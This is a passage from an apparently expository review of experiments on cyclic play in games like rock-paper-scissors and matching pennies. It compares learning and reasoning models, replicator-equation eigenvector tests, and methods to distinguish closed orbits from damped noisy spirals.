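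Winners usually repeated their choice. When a win paid at least 2, losers most often switched to the choice that would have beaten their opponent. This is a best reply to the last round, and it counts against copying as the main cause of the rotation, although copying most naturally leads to the replicator equation.

The frequencies don't fit that equation well either. Near equilibrium, the standard version predicts that groups will cycle 91 times as fast when a win pays 100 as when it pays 1.1. Dividing by average payoffs reduces the predicted ratio to 1.9. The observed frequency was lower with the larger prize (0.018) than with the smaller one (0.031), though Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant trend across the five versions of the game.

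Their own model assumes that a player's next move depends only on whether the last round was a win, a tie or a loss. With response rates taken from the data, it predicted the average cycle frequency to within 0.004 in every version. A model in which players considered only their own last choice predicted almost no rotation. The agreement is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be, because the response rates and the cycle frequencies come from the same records. It does show that memory of one round can account for the rotation, even if players have no view of the group as a whole.

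*The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game* (2019), a review, reports that the model produces cycling even if players who shift are equally likely to go either way, as long as they stay at different rates after wins, ties and losses. For example, when a group has too many rock players, paper players win more often and scissors players lose more often. If winners stay more than losers do, paper players are more likely to stay than scissors players, and the group moves from rock towards paper. The review also calls the model "only a phenomenological model", since it describes the response rates without explaining how people come to have them.

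Players may respond this way because it can raise everyone's earnings. When a win pays more than 2, a decisive round pays the two players more in total than a tie, so everyone can gain from responses that make ties rarer. Average earnings in the experiment were slightly above the equilibrium level. This possible reason does not carry over to zero-sum games, where the two sides can't both gain by rotating.

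### Learning from accumulated payoffs

People might instead respond to everything they have earned so far. Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2012), in *Learning in experimental 2 × 2 games*, tested rules of this kind on the choices of all 864 Bonn subjects:

- Under reinforcement learning, a player adds up the payoffs from each strategy and chooses in proportion to the totals.
- Under impulse matching, a player adds up how much better each strategy would have been than the other in the rounds when it was the better one, with losses counted double, and chooses in proportion to those totals.
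- Under action sampling, a player best-replies to a sample of opponents' past choices, as in the equilibrium of that name.
- Under self-tuning experience-weighted attraction, or EWA, a player counts both the payoffs earned and, at half weight, those missed, and forgets faster when opponents' recent choices look unusual.

Chmura and colleagues simulated groups of eight and found that impulse matching and action sampling came closest to the average choices. Self-tuning EWA best predicted each person's next choice, followed by impulse matching, and only these two did better than a forecast based on the overall frequencies.

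Reinforcement learning would in principle move play around the same cycle, but more slowly than direct best replies, because players must try a strategy to learn its payoff.

With lifetime totals, the rotation soon becomes much slower still, because one more result after t rounds changes the probabilities by only about 1/t, as in fictitious play. Near equilibrium, reinforcement then follows the adjusted replicator equation, but with the logarithm of the number of rounds in place of time. Two hundred rounds amount to 5.3 time units, in which reinforcement would complete a little over half a circuit of game 6, and impulse matching about 0.8 of one. The Bonn groups completed about ten net cycles, so neither rule can be the main source of their rotation, however well impulse matching predicts average choices.

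Self-tuning EWA has a much shorter memory. If opponents split their choices evenly, the rule discards a quarter of the weight on past experience whenever the last two opponents made the same choice, and nothing when they differed, so a player effectively remembers about eight rounds. Play under this rule can keep rotating throughout a session. This is consistent with the rule's success at predicting individual choices, but that success doesn't show that it reproduces a group's rotation.

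### Thinking further ahead

A player who expects the opponent to reply to the last round may respond to that reply in advance. In game 6, a row player who has just chosen the first row would expect the second column next, and so would move to the second row immediately. The following table shows what happens if both players use the same number of reasoning steps.

| Steps | What both players do | Path through the square |
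|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reply to the opponent's last choice | Clockwise |
| 2 | Switch every round | Back and forth between opposite corners |
| 3 | Reply to an opponent who is expected to switch | Counterclockwise |
| 4 | Repeat their last choice | No movement |

The pattern then repeats, so a clockwise turn could come from one step of reasoning or five. Rotation in the direction of the best replies implies only that one-step behaviour outweighs three-step behaviour. Zhao observed that both sides often switched simultaneously in discrete time, which would fit some two-step reasoning.

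*Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning* (Frey and Goldstone, 2013) reduced this ambiguity with a game of 24 choices arranged in a circle. In each round, a player earned a point for every other player whose choice was exactly one below their own. In a second condition, they earned points for choices exactly one above. The 123 subjects played 200 rounds in groups of two to ten. They had six seconds for each choice and saw everyone's choices afterwards.

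Players moved forward by an average of 4.7 choices a round, about a fifth of the circle, and this rate rose by 1.7 choices a round over the session. They also clustered, which earned them more than random play would have. One group accelerated so much that it appeared to be rotating backwards by the end, much as three-step reasoning reverses the direction of rotation in the 2×2 game.

Frey and Goldstone interpret 4.7 choices as 2.35 steps of reasoning, within the range of zero to three found in other games. They assume that each step advances a player by two choices. The rules reward being one choice ahead, and at one choice per step the same data would imply 4.7 steps, well outside that range. Subjects may also have noticed how far the group was jumping and kept pace, without reasoning about anyone's thoughts. The experiment shows that anticipation and stable cycling can occur together,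 but the game was not zero-sum, and the players benefited from moving as a group.

### Humans against an equilibrium computer

In *Man versus Nash*, Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2011) replaced the adapting opponent with a computer that played the equilibrium mixture. In their zero-sum game, the row player wins 1 if both players choose Left, 2 if both choose Right and nothing otherwise, so in equilibrium each player chooses Left two thirds of the time. Thirty students began in fixed pairs, then unknowingly played the computer from round 24 to round 200. Earlier experimenters had also used computer opponents, but had told subjects about them.

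The opponent's past choices therefore contained nothing useful. Even so, tests rejected independence over the last 100 rounds for 15 of the 30 subjects, all of whom switched less often than independent play would predict. Row players chose Left 59 per cent of the time and column players 41 per cent.

Shachat and colleagues modelled this behaviour with four hidden states between which each person moves: always Left, always Right, the equilibrium mixture and an even mixture. By the model's estimates, row players spend 27 per cent of their time in the two pure states in the long run, and column players 36 per cent. A pure phase lasts an estimated 5 to 13 rounds on average, and most such phases ended with the player returning to one of the mixtures. Frequent direct switching between the two pure strategies is clear only in their other game, which was not zero-sum.

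A long swing in one player's choices therefore does not prove that the opponent has changed. But play could have rotated only if subjects reacted to the computer's recent choices, as the copier does with the coin-tosser in matching pennies. The published tests are for streaks, not for such reactions. The experiment does reveal a source of disturbance that lasts for several rounds, whereas in the simplest noisy models the disturbance is drawn anew each round.

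### Testing replicator dynamics with eigenvectors

In *Human Social Cycling Spectrum*, Wang and Yao used the eigenvectors of the replicator equation to predict rotation in O'Neill's card game. An eigenvector describes one of a dynamic model's natural patterns of oscillation near an equilibrium by listing how far each strategy's share swings and at what point in the cycle. The two players' eight card frequencies form 28 pairs, and each pair can be plotted in its own square.

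The main eigenvector predicts that rotation will be strongest between the two players' jokers, a third as strong between one player's joker and a plain card of the other's, a ninth as strong between plain cards on opposite sides, and absent between two cards held by the same player. Wang and Yao found that this pattern accounted for 72 to 86 per cent of the variation among the 28 rotation rates in six data sets from O'Neill, Okano and the Michigan experiment.

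Arithmetic guarantees most of that success. A player's four frequencies add up to one, so when the joker's share rises by 3 points, the plain cards together must lose 3 points, or 1 each on average. The average joker-plain rotation must therefore be a third of the joker-joker rotation, in the opposite direction, and the average plain-plain rotation must be a ninth of it, whatever rule the players followed. In O'Neill's data, the joker-joker rate is −0.038, and the three rates for the row player's joker against the column player's plain cards are 0.009, 0.021 and 0.007, which add up to 0.037 rather than 0.038 because of rounding.

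Wang and Yao found two further patterns in the differences between individual plain cards, where the data could still have disagreed with the theory. Each was about a tenth as strong as the main pattern. One fits players' tendency to reply to particular cards, but Wang and Yao could not explain the other with behavioural game theory.

A later experiment is a fairer test because the predicted pattern changes with the payoffs. In *Theory and Experiment of Dynamic Structure in Four-strategy Game*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) had 96 students play a four-strategy game for 1,000 rounds in late 2020, in 16 groups of six. One payoff was 1/4 for half of the groups and 4 for the other half. The replicator equation predicts that changing this payoff will reverse the rotation between the first and third strategies, and the rotation did reverse, from 0.0021 to −0.0024 per round. The equation also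 predicts no rotation between the second and fourth strategies, and neither version of the game showed a significant amount.

Across the six pairs of strategies, the predictions had correlations of 0.997 and 0.953 with the observed rates. Since the four shares add up to one, only three of the six rates are free to vary, so these correlations are less impressive than they look. They also do little to show which model is right. The standard and adjusted replicator equations predict the same pattern, and both of them, along with three versions of logit dynamics, had correlations of at least 0.944 with the data.

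Models differ more away from the equilibrium. Under the replicator equation, play slows near the edges of the triangle of choice shares, where a strategy has few users. In their comparison of fifteen models, Wang and colleagues mapped speed and rotation across this triangle, using the continuous-time rock-paper-scissors data of Cason and co-workers, and found that play was faster near the edges than near the centre. The replicator equation's correlations with these maps were between 0.34 and 0.56, compared with 0.76 to 0.88 for one version of logit dynamics and 0.80 to 0.92 for projection dynamics, in which a strategy's growth depends on its payoff advantage but not on how many people already use it.

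The eigenvector tests, the map of speeds and the conditional-response model come largely from one research group at Zhejiang University. Some of the data come from elsewhere, and anyone can check the arithmetic, but the interpretation would be more secure if other laboratories had designed experiments to challenge it.

### Telling closed orbits from noisy spirals

Both the closed orbits of the replicator equation and an inward spiral sustained by random choices can produce persistent rotation at a steady radius. The eigenvector tests cannot distinguish between them, because the predicted ratios are the same whether the loops shrink, grow or keep their size. Frey and Goldstone noted that the regular motion in their own game could be a slow approach to a fixed point.

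The matching-pennies data rule out one kind of orbit, in which the players' choice probabilities move smoothly round a circle once every 23 rounds and each player draws independently from them. The circle would need a radius of about 0.36 to produce the observed rotation, and the groups would then have been exactly at the centre in about 140 of the 3,576 rounds analysed. They were there in 485 rounds, close to the 503 expected if every player had chosen by tossing a coin.

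An orbit could survive in another form if most people kept the same choice from round to round and only a few switched. The usual measures of rotation cannot test this. In the equations for win-stay, lose-shift, they reveal a − b but not the inertia, a + b − 1, and the inward pull depends on both. The fraction of a displacement that remains after one round is the square root of

1 − 2a(1 − a) − 2b(1 − b).

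This is less than one whenever players behave at all randomly, so a group that follows the rule always spirals inwards. With a − b fixed at the measured 0.276, inertia is greatest if nobody ever switches away from a winning choice. Even then, only about 1 per cent of a displacement would remain after a full circuit.

Three statistics would separate the possibilities for matching pennies.

| Statistic | Closed orbit | Win-stay, lose-shift, most inertia | Win-stay, lose-shift, no inertia |
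|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a population's share in one round and the next | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Displacement left after one round | 100% | 77% | 28% |
| Rotation over a six-round gap, relative to a one-round gap | 3.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The last row replaces the next round's state in the cross product with the state six rounds later. On an orbit, six rounds are about a quarter of a circuit, so the measured rotation grows. In a quickly damped spiral, the group's state six rounds later depends little on where it was. This statistic is also the safest of the three, because long one-sided phases like those in the computer experiment would raise a population's correlation with its own past but would not, on average, add to the rotation between two populations. With 12 groups and 300 rounds, chance errors would be far smaller than the differences in the table, so existing records could decide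 between the explanations for this game.

An experimenter could measure recovery from existing data by finding the rounds in which a group was unusually far from the centre and tracking its average position afterwards. The comparison should exclude the drop in distance over the first round, since any extreme position is partly due to chance, and that part disappears immediately. A cleaner method would be to displace the group deliberately by having computers play the first row for ten rounds in place of the row players, who would then resume play. If play follows closed orbits, the group should stay at its new distance from the centre, whereas if play follows a damped spiral, the group should return to its usual scatter.
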